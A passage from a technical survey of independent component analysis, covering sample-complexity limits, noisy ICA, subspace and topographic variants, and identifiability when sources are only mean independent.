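Comon's theorem applies equally to a coin flip and to a source that is 99.9 per cent Gaussian. In *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg (2014) study nearly Gaussian sources. They draw each source from a Gaussian with probability 1 − β and from some other fixed distribution with probability β, and let β shrink as the sample size N grows. The threshold for recovering the mixing matrix is at β of order 1/√N.

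Kurtosis gives a rough idea of why. If the other distribution is a fair coin and both distributions have unit variance, the source's excess kurtosis is −2β. The standard error of a kurtosis estimate from N nearly Gaussian samples is about √(24/N). With β = 0.01, the excess kurtosis is −0.02, and it takes 60,000 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.02.

The theorem of Sokol and colleagues compares two matrices A and B with AAᵀ = BBᵀ, which Gaussian sources could not distinguish, when the data are generated with A. For each matrix, it considers the largest gap between the empirical distribution function and the one that the matrix predicts. If √N·β tends to zero, both gaps shrink like 1/√N and have the same limiting distribution, so the wrong matrix fits as well as the right one. If β = N^(−ρ) with ρ below 1/2, the gap for the wrong matrix eventually becomes clearly larger than the gap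 for the right one, provided that the two predictions differ to first order in β.

The result in the theorem may appear only with very large samples. In a simulation with two sources, Sokol and colleagues compared a matrix in which x₁ causes x₂ with one in which x₂ causes x₁. For ρ = 0.25 the results followed the theorem, but for ρ between 0.3 and 0.5 they were unclear even at 50,000 samples. The number of samples needed grows exponentially in 1/(1/2 − ρ).

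Sokol and colleagues take their result to suggest that nobody can estimate A consistently when β falls as fast as 1/√N. That is right for some contaminating distributions and wrong for others. If the contamination is uniform, its density is at most a constant times the Gaussian's, and then no test of any kind can separate A from B once √N·β tends to zero. A coin is different. Suppose N is 100 million and β is one in a million, so that √N·β is only 0.01. About 100 values of each source are then exactly +1 or −1. When s₁ is +1, the observation lies on a line parallel to a₂, so with two sources the contaminated samples fall on four lines, about 50 to a line. Three of the other samples lie on a common line with probability zero, so one could find the four lines and read off both columns exactly. (A little measurement noise would blur the lines and spoil this.)

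### Square mixtures in many dimensions

Now suppose that the sources are far from Gaussian and the difficulty comes from the dimension. Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, assume that every source has excess kurtosis bounded away from zero and infinity, and slightly more than eight finite moments. They measure error by the sine of the angle between a true column and its estimate, after whitening. No method can guarantee an expected error below a constant times √(n/N), and one method achieves this rate once N exceeds a constant times n.

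So in principle the number of samples need only grow linearly with the dimension. But the method that achieves this is unusable, because it estimates the kurtosis separately in as many as 9ⁿ directions, a number with 733 digits when n = 768, and then fits a tensor to all the estimates.

Auddy and Yuan prove that maximising the sample kurtosis fails when N is much smaller than n², even if the exact maximum can be found. A whitened observation has length about √n, so in the direction of any single observation, that observation alone contributes about n²/N to the average fourth power. With n = 768 and N = 100,000, this contribution is 5.9, which exceeds the excess kurtosis of 3 for a Laplace source. The maximum therefore tends to be at a direction nearly perpendicular to every column.

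Efficient algorithms seem to need about n² samples. The evidence comes from low-degree polynomial algorithms, whose output is a polynomial in the data of degree at most about log n. Auddy and Yuan show that no such algorithm is consistent when the number of samples N is below a constant times n²/(log n)¹⁰. These algorithms include many standard methods, such as power iteration, and theorists treat their failure as a sign that a problem is hard for all fast algorithms, although it doesn't prove that. The theorem describes how the requirement grows with n, but it gives no useful bound for a network of width 768, because (log n)¹⁰ is then about 170 million and n²/(log n)¹⁰ is less than one.

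On the positive side, Auddy and Yuan reach n² with a version of FastICA that differs mainly in where it starts. A random start has an inner product of only about √(log n/n) with the nearest column, and it would take exponentially many restarts to do much better. Their method instead contracts the order-four cumulant tensor with a random n-by-n Gaussian matrix G, which gives

Σ κ₄(sⱼ)(aⱼᵀGaⱼ) aⱼaⱼᵀ.

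The random weights separate the columns even if all the kurtoses are equal. If we draw G on the order of n² times, the draw with the largest singular value probably gives one column a clearly larger weight than the others, so the corresponding singular vector is a good starting point for FastICA. About log n steps then reduce the error to the optimal √(n/N).

Estimating the tensor by directly flattening the sample average of the fourth-order products would require n³ samples, because it includes a noisy estimate of the average of xxᵀ. For whitened data, the average of xxᵀ is the identity, so the method replaces the estimate with this known value. The flattened tensor still takes a lot of memory. At n = 768 it has 589,824 rows and would take about 2.8 terabytes to store in double precision.

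### How FastICA gets stuck

Most people who run FastICA start it at random. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) study how many samples it needs from a random start. Their synthetic data are Gaussian in every direction but one, where they add a variable that takes two values with equal probability. They then whiten the data so that the covariance doesn't reveal this direction.

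Recovery needs about n⁴ samples, which can be seen from the FastICA step for kurtosis. With exact expectations, the step turns a weight z on the hidden direction into κ₄z³ and removes everything else, so a single step would find the direction. A random start has z of about 1/√n, so the signal after the step has length of order n^(−3/2). With N samples, each of the n coordinates also has an error of order 1/√N, so the total error has length about √(n/N). The signal is larger than the error only when N exceeds about n⁴.

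The theorem of Ricci and colleagues agrees with this estimate and extends it to contrasts such as log cosh. For one step from a random start:

- with N of order n⁴, the squared overlap with the hidden direction is close to one;
- between n³ and n⁴, it is at most of order N/n⁴;
- below n³, it stays at order 1/n, where it started.

FastICA can take more than one step, however. When Ricci and colleagues drew n^3.2 fresh samples for every step, it found the direction, though more slowly and with large fluctuations. With n² samples, it did not find the direction. Applying the rough estimate repeatedly explains the success at n^3.2. The squared overlap rises from n^(−1) to n^(−0.8), then to n^(−0.2), and the third step recovers the direction. I therefore think that immediate recovery needs n⁴ samples, and that eventual recovery needs somewhat more than n³ per step.

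Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method used to train neural networks, needs fewer samples for the same problem. It takes one new sample at a time and needs about n³ in total, up to logarithmic factors. Ricci and colleagues reduce this to about n² by averaging the objective over a wide neighbourhood of the current direction, which steepens the flat region around a random start. This smoothing helps when the objective is kurtosis, but not when it is log cosh.

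At n = 768, leaving out all constants and logarithms, these powers are:

| Samples | Value at n = 768 | What they are enough for |
|---|---|---|
| n | 768 | estimation with unlimited computing time |
| n² | 589,824 | the best known efficient algorithms |
| n³ | 453 million | plain SGD with one hidden direction |
| n⁴ | 348 billion | one step of FastICA with one hidden direction |

Liu and Han ran FastICA on a million activations per layer, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. But the table covers a hard case, one hidden coin in Gaussian noise. On patches of ImageNet photographs, Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA made no progress with 2n samples but identified a non-Gaussian direction with 2n², far fewer than their theory would suggest.

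It is not fully settled why images are easier. Skewness can't be the reason, because the usual contrasts are symmetric and don't depend on it. Heavy tails alone don't change the powers either, since these were the same for a hidden Laplace variable as for a coin. Ricci and colleagues suggest the reason is the strength of the non-Gaussianity. The rough estimate supports them, because the signal is proportional to the kurtosis and the number of samples needed is therefore inversely proportional to its square. A sparse source with an excess kurtosis of 47 would need about 550 times fewer samples than one with a kurtosis of −2. Images also have many non-Gaussian directions, and a random start only has to align well with one of them.

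### Ten sources in the plane

For a square mixture, good algorithms need a number of samples that grows as a modest power of n. Overcomplete mixtures can need far more. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this in which almost everything is known beforehand.

Ten independent sources enter two observed coordinates along equally spaced lines, 18 degrees apart. The columns all have the same known length, and the sources all have the same known density,

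φ(s)[1 + (s⁴ − 6s² + 3)/6],

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. It has a central peak with a small bump on each side, and its excess kurtosis is 4. The only unknown is the angle by which the whole arrangement of columns has been rotated. Rotating it by 18 degrees merely reorders the columns and flips a sign, so the angle matters only up to multiples of 18 degrees.

To guarantee an error below 4.5 degrees with probability at least 75 per cent for every true angle, any method needs at least about 60.3 million observations. This is a modest target, since a blind guess succeeds half the time.

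The mixture doesn't look Gaussian, either. Every projection has an excess kurtosis of 0.6, which can usually be detected with a thousand observations. But because the kurtosis is the same in every direction, it carries no information about the angle.

The equal spacing is to blame. Write m for the number of sources and ψ for the angle of a unit vector t. At order k, the cumulant tensor depends on the rotation θ only through

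Σ cosᵏ(θ + jπ/m − ψ),

summed over j from 0 to m − 1. The k-th power of a cosine is a sum of waves with frequencies k, k − 2, k − 4 and so on. When we add up a wave of even frequency at m equally spaced angles, the total is zero unless the frequency is a multiple of 2m. For even k below 2m, only the constant term survives, and for odd k the cumulants vanish because the sources are symmetric. The case m = 3 has already appeared: the two matrices for three coins, whose cumulants first differed at order six, are rotations of each other after whitening.

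With ten sources, the first informative order is 20, and the information there is weak. As the columns rotate, the average twentieth power of a projection rises or falls by only about 122 from a value of more than 650 million.

A bad statistic doesn't prove that a problem is hard, so Xiao and colleagues compare the full densities. They take two rotations 9 degrees apart, as different as two rotations can be here, and compute the squared Hellinger distance between them,

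H² = ∫ (√p − √q)²,

where p and q are the densities of a single observation. It is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. An estimator that met the target could also tell these two rotations apart, with an error probability of at most 1/4 for each. For N observations the squared distance is at most N·H², and a test that good requires it to be at least 1/4. Hence N must be at least 1/(4H²), which is the 60.3 million.

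Xiao and colleagues also give an estimator that is sure to succeed with 64/H² observations, or about 15.4 billion. It converts each observation to polar coordinates, with radius R and angle ψ, and averages exp(2imψ), whose phase gives the rotation. The phase reverses at some radii, so a plain average partly cancels. The estimator therefore weights each observation by a function of R, computed from the known density, so that the signs agree. The radius alone carries no information about the rotation, because its distribution is the same for every rotation.

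Ten sources probably require much closer to 60 million observations than 15 billion. In simulations with three, four and five sources, the weighted estimator succeeded in 75 to 78 per cent of trials when N was about 0.5/H², compared with 48 to 65 per cent without the weights. At the same ratio, ten sources would need about 120 million observations.

The required sample size grows exponentially with the number of sources. For this density, the bounds imply that each additional source eventually multiplies the sample size by between about 4.6 and 10.7, though the exact rate is still unknown.

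### How special is the example?

Equal spacing is the worst arrangement for finding a common rotation, and small known departures from it help a lot. If the columns are unevenly spread, the covariance varies with direction, and its longest axis turns with the columns. Xiao and colleagues show that finding the rotation then takes at most on the order of 1/(z²ε²) observations, where ε is the angular error and z measures how uneven the columns are. For ten random directions, z would typically be around 0.6, and the rotation would be easy to find.

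This fix requires knowing the angles between the columns. In a real ICA problem they are unknown too, and whitening removes any information the covariance held about them. The bound still holds in the worst case, because the columns could be equally spaced, but it doesn't show that a typical arrangement is as hard to recover.

The smooth density also matters. If the ten sources were coins and there was no noise, each observation would be one of finitely many points, and its radius would narrow down which signs the coins had taken, so a few observations would determine the angle. With some Gaussian noise added to each coin, the distributions for different rotations again become exponentially close as the number of sources grows.

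An earlier lower bound shows that this kind of difficulty can also arise without a perfectly regular arrangement. In *The More, the Merrier*, Anderson, Belkin and colleagues (2013) draw k² random directions in n dimensions. With high probability, these contain two disjoint subsets that can be used as the columns of A and B to produce almost indistinguishable noisy mixtures. The difference between the two distributions is exponentially small in (k/log k)^(1/n), so for fixed n the number of samples needed to tell them apart grows faster than any power of k.

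Their construction starts from two collections of Gaussian clusters that have nearly the same overall density but no cluster centre in common. If we draw a Poisson-distributed number of points from one collection and add them as vectors, the numbers of points from different clusters are independent Poisson variables. Apart from noise, the sum is therefore an ICA mixture whose mixing matrix has the cluster centres as its columns.

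The two results are hard to compare directly. Anderson and colleagues use random directions, but they choose the Poisson sources to suit the pair of matrices and add Gaussian noise. Xiao and colleagues fix one source density in advance and have no noise, but they need the symmetric arrangement. The earlier bound also shows the role of dimension. Its exponent 1/n weakens it rapidly as n grows, and Fourier PCA usually needs only a polynomial number of samples for up to n(n−1)/2 sources. Recovering ten sources can therefore be hopeless in two dimensions, but usually isn't in five.

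### Whitening when there is noise

Gaussian noise leaves the columns identifiable, but whitening no longer makes them orthogonal, because the noise adds to the covariance.

Take two coins with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular to begin with, and add the same Gaussian variable g, of variance 1, to both coordinates:

x₁ = s₁ + g
x₂ = s₂ + g

Both variances are 2 and the covariance is 1. After whitening, the two columns are 120 degrees apart, so an algorithm that looks for perpendicular directions cannot return both of them, even with an infinite sample.

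Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Provable ICA with Unknown Gaussian Noise*, replace the covariance with a matrix that the noise cannot affect. The fourth cumulant of the projection u·x is the sum of κ₄(sⱼ)(aⱼ·u)⁴, with no contribution from the noise. Its matrix of second derivatives with respect to u is

12 Σ κ₄(sⱼ)(aⱼ·u)² aⱼaⱼᵀ = ADAᵀ,

where D is diagonal. If the kurtoses are all positive, we can factor this matrix as BBᵀ and multiply the data by B⁻¹. (If they are all negative, as for coins, we change the sign first.) The columns of B⁻¹A are then orthogonal, though of different lengths, which is why Arora and colleagues call the step quasi-whitening. In the example with u = (1, 2), it divides x₁ by √24 and x₂ by √96, and the columns stay perpendicular.

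A search based on the fourth cumulant works as long as the columns are orthogonal. Arora and colleagues prove that the complete algorithm recovers A and the noise covariance when the sources are coin flips, with time and samples polynomial in n and in the inverse of the error. When an algorithm finds the columns one by one, errors in the first few can build up and ruin the rest. Earlier analyses had missed this problem, which Arora and colleagues also address.

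If some kurtoses are positive and others negative, ADAᵀ has no such factorisation. Belkin, Rademacher and Voss (2013), in *Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise*, get around this with the full cumulant tensor. Contracting it with a matrix M gives ADAᵀ with diagonal entries

dⱼ = κ₄(sⱼ) aⱼᵀMaⱼ.

The first contraction of the tensor uses M = I and gives a matrix C. The second uses M = C⁻¹. Since aⱼᵀC⁻¹aⱼ = 1/(κ₄(sⱼ)‖aⱼ‖²), the kurtosis cancels and each diagonal entry is 1/‖aⱼ‖², which is positive.

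The guarantee for this step requires a number of samples proportional to n¹⁰ and to the sixteenth power of the condition number of A, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. At n = 768, n¹⁰ alone is about 7 × 10²⁸. Such bounds can be very loose, and the method may need far fewer samples than the proof requires. The problem in practice is that the matrix estimated from a finite sample may not be positive definite, in which case it has no square root.

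Voss, Belkin and Rademacher (2018), in *A Pseudo-Euclidean Iteration for Optimal Recovery in Noisy ICA*, drop the square root altogether. They take any matrix C = ADAᵀ whose diagonal entries dⱼ are non-zero, with whatever signs, and use uᵀC⁻¹v in place of the ordinary inner product of u and v. Two different columns then have product zero, so they count as orthogonal without any change of coordinates. If f(u) is the fourth cumulant of u·x, each step replaces u with the gradient of f at C⁻¹u, rescaled to length one. Writing u as a combination of the columns with coefficients αⱼ, this gives new coefficients proportional to

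κ₄(sⱼ)αⱼ³/dⱼ³.

The method cubes the coefficients at every step, as FastICA does, and the signs don't cause problems. In simulations, it needed significantly fewer samples than its predecessor, which used quasi-whitening.

### Getting the sources back out of the noise

Even with A known exactly, noise makes it impossible to recover the source values exactly, and A⁻¹ is usually not the best matrix to apply. Voss and colleagues judge an estimate by the power of the wanted source divided by the combined power of the other sources and the noise. The best matrix by this standard is

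W = Aᵀ cov(x)⁻¹.

In the example with two coins, A⁻¹ estimates s₁ by x₁ = s₁ + g, for a ratio of 1. The better formula gives

(2x₁ − x₂)/3 = (2s₁ − s₂ + g)/3,

for a ratio of 4/(1 + 1) = 2. It lets in some of the second source in order to cancel part of the noise.

This formula depends only on the covariance of x and the directions of the columns, and the data determine both. The data do not determine how much Gaussian variance belongs to the sources and how much to the noise. Moving variance from one to the other changes the value of the ratio, but the matrix that maximises it stays the same up to scale.

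### Scoring a noisy solution

No single algorithm is best for all sources. Methods based on kurtosis do badly when several sources have zero kurtosis or very heavy tails, and log cosh leads to false solutions for some distributions. Running several algorithms and keeping the best answer would help, but with real data the true A is unknown, so the answers can't be compared against it. In *Nonparametric Evaluation of Noisy ICA Solutions*, Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) propose a score for choosing among the answers without knowing A.

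Without noise, one could check whether the outputs y = Wx are independent by comparing their joint characteristic function with the product of the separate ones. Correlated noise makes the two differ even when W is correct. Kumar and colleagues correct for this using V, the covariance matrix of y, and diag(V), which keeps only its diagonal. The score is the absolute difference between

E[exp(i t·y)] · exp(−½ tᵀdiag(V)t)

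and

E[exp(i t₁y₁)] ··· E[exp(i tₙyₙ)] · exp(−½ tᵀVt).

For the correct W, correlated noise reduces the joint characteristic function by a factor that depends on its whole covariance, and the product by a factor that depends only on the diagonal. Each correction multiplies its side by the other side's factor, so the difference is zero. The noise covariance doesn't have to be known, because V is computed directly from the data. For non-Gaussian sources and an invertible W, Kumar and colleagues prove that the score is zero at every t only if W recovers the sources up to order, scale and noise.

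The score at a single t may be close to zero by accident, so it is averaged over random t drawn from a standard Gaussian. In a test that moved gradually from a wrong mixing matrix to the true one, the average score fell along with the actual error. The average score serves only to choose among finished solutions, because minimising it directly would be slow and difficult without whitening.

Estimating the score also takes data. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved distributions, the sampling error with n sources and N samples is at most of order √(n³/N), up to logarithms, for all candidate matrices at once. Comparing only a few candidates should take fewer samples. But drawing t from a standard Gaussian becomes a poor choice in high dimensions. If the outputs have unit variance and are not far from Gaussian, both terms in the score shrink exponentially with n, faster than the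 sampling error does. A rough calculation suggests that N has to exceed about 1.5ⁿ for the score to stand out from the sampling error, which is 3,300 samples for 20 sources and more than 600 million for 50. Drawing t closer to zero would avoid much of this shrinkage.

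## How far can the independence of the sources be relaxed?

Whitening a square mixture leaves only a rotation unknown. An assumption about the sources is then enough to identify A if the only rotations of the true sources that also satisfy it are those that reorder the sources or flip their signs. Independence is enough when at most one source is Gaussian, but uncorrelatedness alone is not. Many real sources are uncorrelated but not independent. For instance, the returns on different stocks may be uncorrelated but still volatile on the same days.

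### Independent groups of sources

One way to weaken independence is to require it only between groups of sources, and let the sources within a group depend on one another in any way. Cardoso introduced this model as multidimensional ICA, and it is now usually called independent subspace analysis. In a recording of a pregnant woman's heartbeat, for example, the mother's heart can count as a group of two sources and the fetus's as a group of one.

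The model does not fix the axes inside a group. If S₁ is the vector of sources in the first group and A₁ contains the corresponding columns of the mixing matrix, then LS₁ and A₁L⁻¹ describe the data equally well for every invertible matrix L. The columns of A₁ and A₁L⁻¹ span the same subspace, and we can recover at most that subspace.

Even the subspaces are not unique without a further condition. If four sources are all independent and we look for two groups of two, we can put s₁ with s₂ and s₃ with s₄, or s₁ with s₃ and s₂ with s₄, which gives different subspaces. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis therefore requires each group to be irreducible, meaning that no invertible linear transformation splits it into independent parts. The four sources then have to form four groups of one. If x has a finite covariance matrix and no independent Gaussian component, the decomposition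 into irreducible groups is unique up to the order of the groups and the axes inside each. The data therefore determine the number and sizes of the groups as well as their subspaces. Any Gaussian sources together form one more subspace, whose axes are again arbitrary. Cardoso's proposal did not include a uniqueness result, and *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* also makes irreducibility the key condition.

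Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, projected images onto several subspaces and made the lengths of the projections as independent as possible. The choice of perpendicular axes inside each subspace is arbitrary, and it does not affect these lengths. The resulting features respond to a pattern regardless of its phase or small shifts, much as complex cells in the visual cortex do.

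Sometimes ordinary ICA can do most of the work. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, prove that under certain conditions one can run ICA first and sort the outputs into groups afterwards. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* gives a sufficient condition in terms of the entropy H. For whitened sources u₁, …, u_d in one group, it is

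H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

for every unit vector w. A group with a spherical distribution, one that no rotation changes, satisfies this with equality, because all its projections have the same entropy. So does a two-dimensional group that looks the same after a 90-degree turn, if we take the direction of lowest entropy as the first axis. The second axis then has the same entropy, and no direction between them has less.

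Theis ran three ICA algorithms 100 times on a mixture of a two-dimensional group and a single source. None of them ever recovered the original mixing matrix, as expected when the axes within the group are arbitrary, but two, including JADE, found the subspaces. JADE looks for the rotation that best diagonalises a set of fourth-order cumulant matrices. Theis's own algorithm extends JADE by reordering the columns afterwards, so that the remaining off-diagonal entries gather in blocks. On 100 noisy 40-by-40 matrices with ten hidden blocks, this block-finding step recovered every block size. It needs a threshold below which entries count as zero, which is not easy to choose.

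### Sources that share a scale

Dependence can also take a more specific form. Let

s₁ = σε₁ and s₂ = σε₂,

where σ is a positive random scale, ε₁ and ε₂ have mean zero and variance one, and all three are independent. We can take E[σ²] = 1, so that the sources have variance one too. They are uncorrelated, since E[s₁s₂] = E[σ²]E[ε₁]E[ε₂] = 0. But

cum(s₁, s₁, s₂, s₂) = E[σ⁴] − (E[σ²])²,

which is the variance of σ². The sources are therefore dependent unless σ is constant. The other kind of cross-cumulant behaves differently:

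cum(s₁, s₂, s₂, s₂) = E[σ⁴]E[ε₁]E[ε₂³] = 0.

A large s₂ suggests that σ is large and hence that s₁ is probably far from zero, but it gives no information about the sign of s₁.

Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, built a model on this kind of dependence. They had noticed that the components ICA finds in real data are often clearly dependent, and earlier work on photographs had found that the outputs of image filters tend to be large together. Topographic ICA arranges the sources on a line or a grid and lets neighbours share part of their scale:

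s_i = σ_iε_i, with σ_i = φ(h(i,1)u₁ + … + h(i,n)u_n).

The u_k are non-negative variables, independent of one another and of the ε_i, and φ is an increasing or decreasing function. If the sources are arranged on a line, h(i,k) can be 1 when i and k are within a fixed distance of each other and 0 otherwise. Two sources whose neighbourhoods do not overlap are independent. If every neighbourhood contains only one source, the model is ordinary ICA.

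The exact likelihood contains an integral over all the u_k that has no closed form. Hyvärinen and colleagues replace it with a lower bound, derived for Gaussian ε_i, and maximise

Σ_t Σ_j G(Σ_i h(i,j)(w_i·x_t)²) + N log |det W|,

where x_t is the t-th sample and w_i is the i-th row of the unmixing matrix W. The inner sum is the total energy in neighbourhood j, and G is a convex function such as −√y. For whitened data and an orthogonal W, the last term is zero and each neighbourhood has a fixed average energy. A convex G then favours rotations that leave a neighbourhood nearly silent in most samples and very active in a few. The user has to choose the neighbourhoods in advance.

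*Correlated topographic analysis* (Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues, 2013) also lets neighbouring sources be linearly correlated, as features in a neural network may be. When sources are correlated, whitening no longer makes the mixing matrix orthogonal.

### Identifying A from the zeros of one tensor

Topographic ICA had an algorithm but no proof that the data determine the matrix A that mixes the sources. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, supplied such a proof when they studied which entries of the sources' cumulant tensor need to be zero. They assume uncorrelated sources with variance one and a square mixture.

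Mesters and Zwiernik's first theorem requires the sources' tensor to be diagonal at only one order r ≥ 3. If at most one of its diagonal entries is zero, κᵣ(x) identifies A. Full independence is a much stronger condition, because it makes the tensors of every order diagonal. The theorem covers, for example, skewed sources that are mean independent, meaning that the expected value of each source does not depend on the values of the others. Every off-diagonal third-order entry contains some source exactly once, so mean independence makes it zero. In their example from economics, shocks to supply and demand should not predict each other, but theory does not determine whether they are volatile at the same time.

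Symmetric sources have no third cumulants, and at order four a common scale leaves cum(s₁, s₁, s₂, s₂) non-zero. For these sources Mesters and Zwiernik use a weaker pattern, in which an entry may be non-zero only if every source appears in it an even number of times. Flipping the sign of any source leaves such a tensor unchanged. At order four it identifies A if the sums

cum(s₁, s₁, s_j, s_j) + … + cum(sₙ, sₙ, s_j, s_j)

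differ for all j.

To prove this, suppose that rotating the sources by Q gives another tensor T′ with the same pattern. Flipping the sign of one rotated source leaves T′ unchanged. In the original coordinates, this flip is a reflection that reverses one row of Q, so the reflection leaves the original tensor T unchanged. Summing T over a repeated pair of indices gives a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the sums above, and the reflection must leave this matrix unchanged too. Because the diagonal entries all differ, only reflections along the coordinate axes leave the matrix unchanged. Every row of Q therefore lies along an axis, so Q only reorders the sources and flips signs.

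When n sources share one scale, each sum is κ₄(s_j) plus n − 1 times the variance of σ². The condition therefore requires the sources to have different fourth cumulants, which they do exactly when the ε_j have different fourth cumulants.

### Pairwise mean independence

Ribot and colleagues relax independence further, requiring only pairwise mean independence, E[s_i | s_j] = E[s_i] for every i ≠ j. Knowing one source never changes the expected value of another, though knowing two together might change the expected value of a third. Independence implies mean independence, which implies pairwise mean independence, which implies that the sources are uncorrelated.

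In terms of cumulants, the condition makes

cum(s_i, s_j, …, s_j) = 0

at every order, and for sources with light enough tails the converse holds too. For ten sources at order four, independence leaves 10 of the 715 distinct entries free, and pairwise mean independence leaves 625.

The r-th cumulant of a projection w·x of the whitened data, as a function of the unit vector w, shows why so few zeros can be enough. Its slope at column a_j in the direction of a_i is r times cum(s_i, s_j, …, s_j). Under pairwise mean independence all these slopes are zero, so every column is a stationary point. A column need not be a maximum, and there are usually other stationary points. But for a generic tensor of this kind, the columns are the only set of n mutually perpendicular stationary directions. This uniqueness, which Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik had proved in earlier work on tensors, makes A identifiable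 for generic pairwise mean independent sources. Mesters and Zwiernik had conjectured the result and proved it for two sources.

Take an independent pair, with s₁ uniform and s₂ a coin. The fourth cumulant of a projection at angle θ is

−1.2 cos⁴θ − 2 sin⁴θ.

It is stationary along the two axes and where tan²θ = 0.6, at about 38 degrees on either side of the first axis. The latter two directions are about 76 degrees apart, so they cannot serve as perpendicular columns. With two uniform sources, they would be at 45 degrees on either side and therefore perpendicular, giving a second solution.

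Higher-order statistics do not help when two independent sources are symmetric and have the same distribution, because their sum and difference are also pairwise mean independent. For example, the directions of two fair coins can be identified by assuming full independence, but not by assuming only pairwise mean independence.

### Conditions at orders three and four

Ribot and colleagues give conditions for recovering A from one tensor. At order three, at most one source may have a zero third cumulant. At order four, the sources' fourth cumulants must all be different.

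We can check these for two sources that share a scale σ, which is 2 with probability 1/5 and 1/2 with probability 4/5. Then σ² has mean 1 and variance 2.25. In every row of the table, cum(s₁, s₁, s₂, s₂) is 2.25 and cum(s₁, s₂, s₂, s₂) is zero.

| ε₁ and ε₂ | Third cumulants of s₁, s₂ | Fourth cumulants of s₁, s₂ | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| two Gaussians | 0, 0 | 6.75, 6.75 | neither |
| two coins | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | neither |
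| a coin and a Gaussian | 0, 0 | 0.25, 6.75 | order four |
| two exponentials, minus their means | 3.4, 3.4 | 26.25, 26.25 | order three |

If the ε_i are Gaussian, no method can separate the sources. For each value of σ, the density of the pair depends only on the distance from the origin, and this remains true after averaging over σ. Rotating the sources therefore leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Both sources have an excess kurtosis of 6.75, so neither is Gaussian, and the classical requirement of at most one Gaussian source is met. Without independence, that requirement is not enough to identify the sources.

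For two sources the conditions are exact, and Mesters and Zwiernik's theorem makes the order-three condition exact for any number of mean independent sources. But Ribot and colleagues state both conditions for pairwise mean independent sources in general, and that is too broad. Suppose three sources have third cumulants of 1 and cum(s₁, s₂, s₃) = −1/2, which pairwise mean independence allows. The third cumulant of a projection with weights t₁, t₂ and t₃ is

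t₁³ + t₂³ + t₃³ − 3t₁t₂t₃,

and this polynomial depends only on t₁ + t₂ + t₃ and the length of t. Any rotation about the direction (1, 1, 1) leaves it unchanged, so the third-order tensor cannot identify A even though no third cumulant is zero. Exceptions like this have measure zero and do not affect the generic theorem.

### Can the assumption be weakened further?

Pairwise mean independence consists of n(n−1) separate conditions, because s₁ can be mean independent of s₂ without the reverse being true. For example, if s₁ is uniform between −1 and 1 and s₂ = s₁², then the mean of s₁ given s₂ is always zero, but the mean of s₂ given s₁ is s₁², which varies with s₁. Ribot and colleagues state that dropping any one of these conditions makes A generically unidentifiable from the cumulant tensor of any single order.

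The argument is clearest for two sources at order four. If we keep only the condition that s₁ is mean independent of s₂, we know only that a₂ is a stationary point of the projection's fourth cumulant, viewed as a function of direction. This cumulant has a maximum and a minimum in different directions, which are generically not perpendicular. Either direction could be a₂, with a₁ perpendicular to it, and we cannot tell from the tensor which is right.

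The theorem doesn't hold as widely as stated. At odd orders, the maximum and minimum of a projection's cumulant are at opposite points on the same line, and there may be no other stationary direction. For example, if cum(s₁, s₁, s₂) = 1, κ₃(s₂) = 3 and the other third-order entries are zero, the third cumulant of a projection at angle θ is 3 sin θ. Only a₂ and its opposite are stationary, so the one remaining condition still identifies A. With three or more sources, the proof rotates two of them without accounting for the fact that this generally breaks their conditions with the third. Even for two sources at order four, a false solution usually won't fit the order-six tensor, so the whole distribution may still determine A.

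### When assuming independence hurts

A common scale can make standard ICA choose the wrong directions. Write v for the variance of σ². The excess kurtosis of a projection at angle θ is then

3v + (1 + v)(κ₄(ε₁) cos⁴θ + κ₄(ε₂) sin⁴θ),

so the shared scale adds 3v in every direction. With the two coins in the table, each source has an excess kurtosis of only 0.25, and the 45-degree mixture has 3.5. An algorithm that maximises absolute kurtosis returns the mixture, however much data it has.

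Mesters and Zwiernik found the same effect in simulations. They drew 1,000 datasets of 200 samples from two sources with an exponentially distributed common scale, and measured the Amari error, which for two perpendicular directions runs from 0 when they are correct to 1 when they are off by 45 degrees. When both ε_i came from a distribution with two well-separated peaks, four of the six ICA methods had errors between 0.64 and 0.67, worse than the average of 0.44 for a random rotation. By the formula above, these sources have an excess kurtosis of about 5.3 and the 45-degree mixture about 10.1. Topographic ICA did even worse on these sources, with an error of 0.91, but its error was 0.05 when the ε_i were sharply peaked and closer to the shape its objective assumes.

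The estimator that Mesters and Zwiernik based on the even-index pattern had an error of only 0.12 to 0.18 on the two-peaked sources. This advantage is hard to interpret, because the estimator's error was about 0.3 even when the ε_i were Gaussian, which made the sources spherical and left no information about the rotation in the data. In a second experiment, all the sources were spherical by construction. The ICA methods had errors of 0.42 to 0.46, as guessing would, while the new estimator had errors of 0.21 to 0.27. It must have used some information about the true matrix that didn't come from the data, perhaps from the starting point of its search.

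Ribot and colleagues' algorithm for pairwise mean independent sources whitens the data, estimates the fourth-order cumulant tensor and looks for the rotation whose outputs y minimise

Σ cum(y_i, y_j, y_j, y_j)²,

summed over all i ≠ j. It uses gradient descent on the set of orthogonal matrices. For comparison, they also ran a version that tries to make every off-diagonal entry zero, as independence would require.

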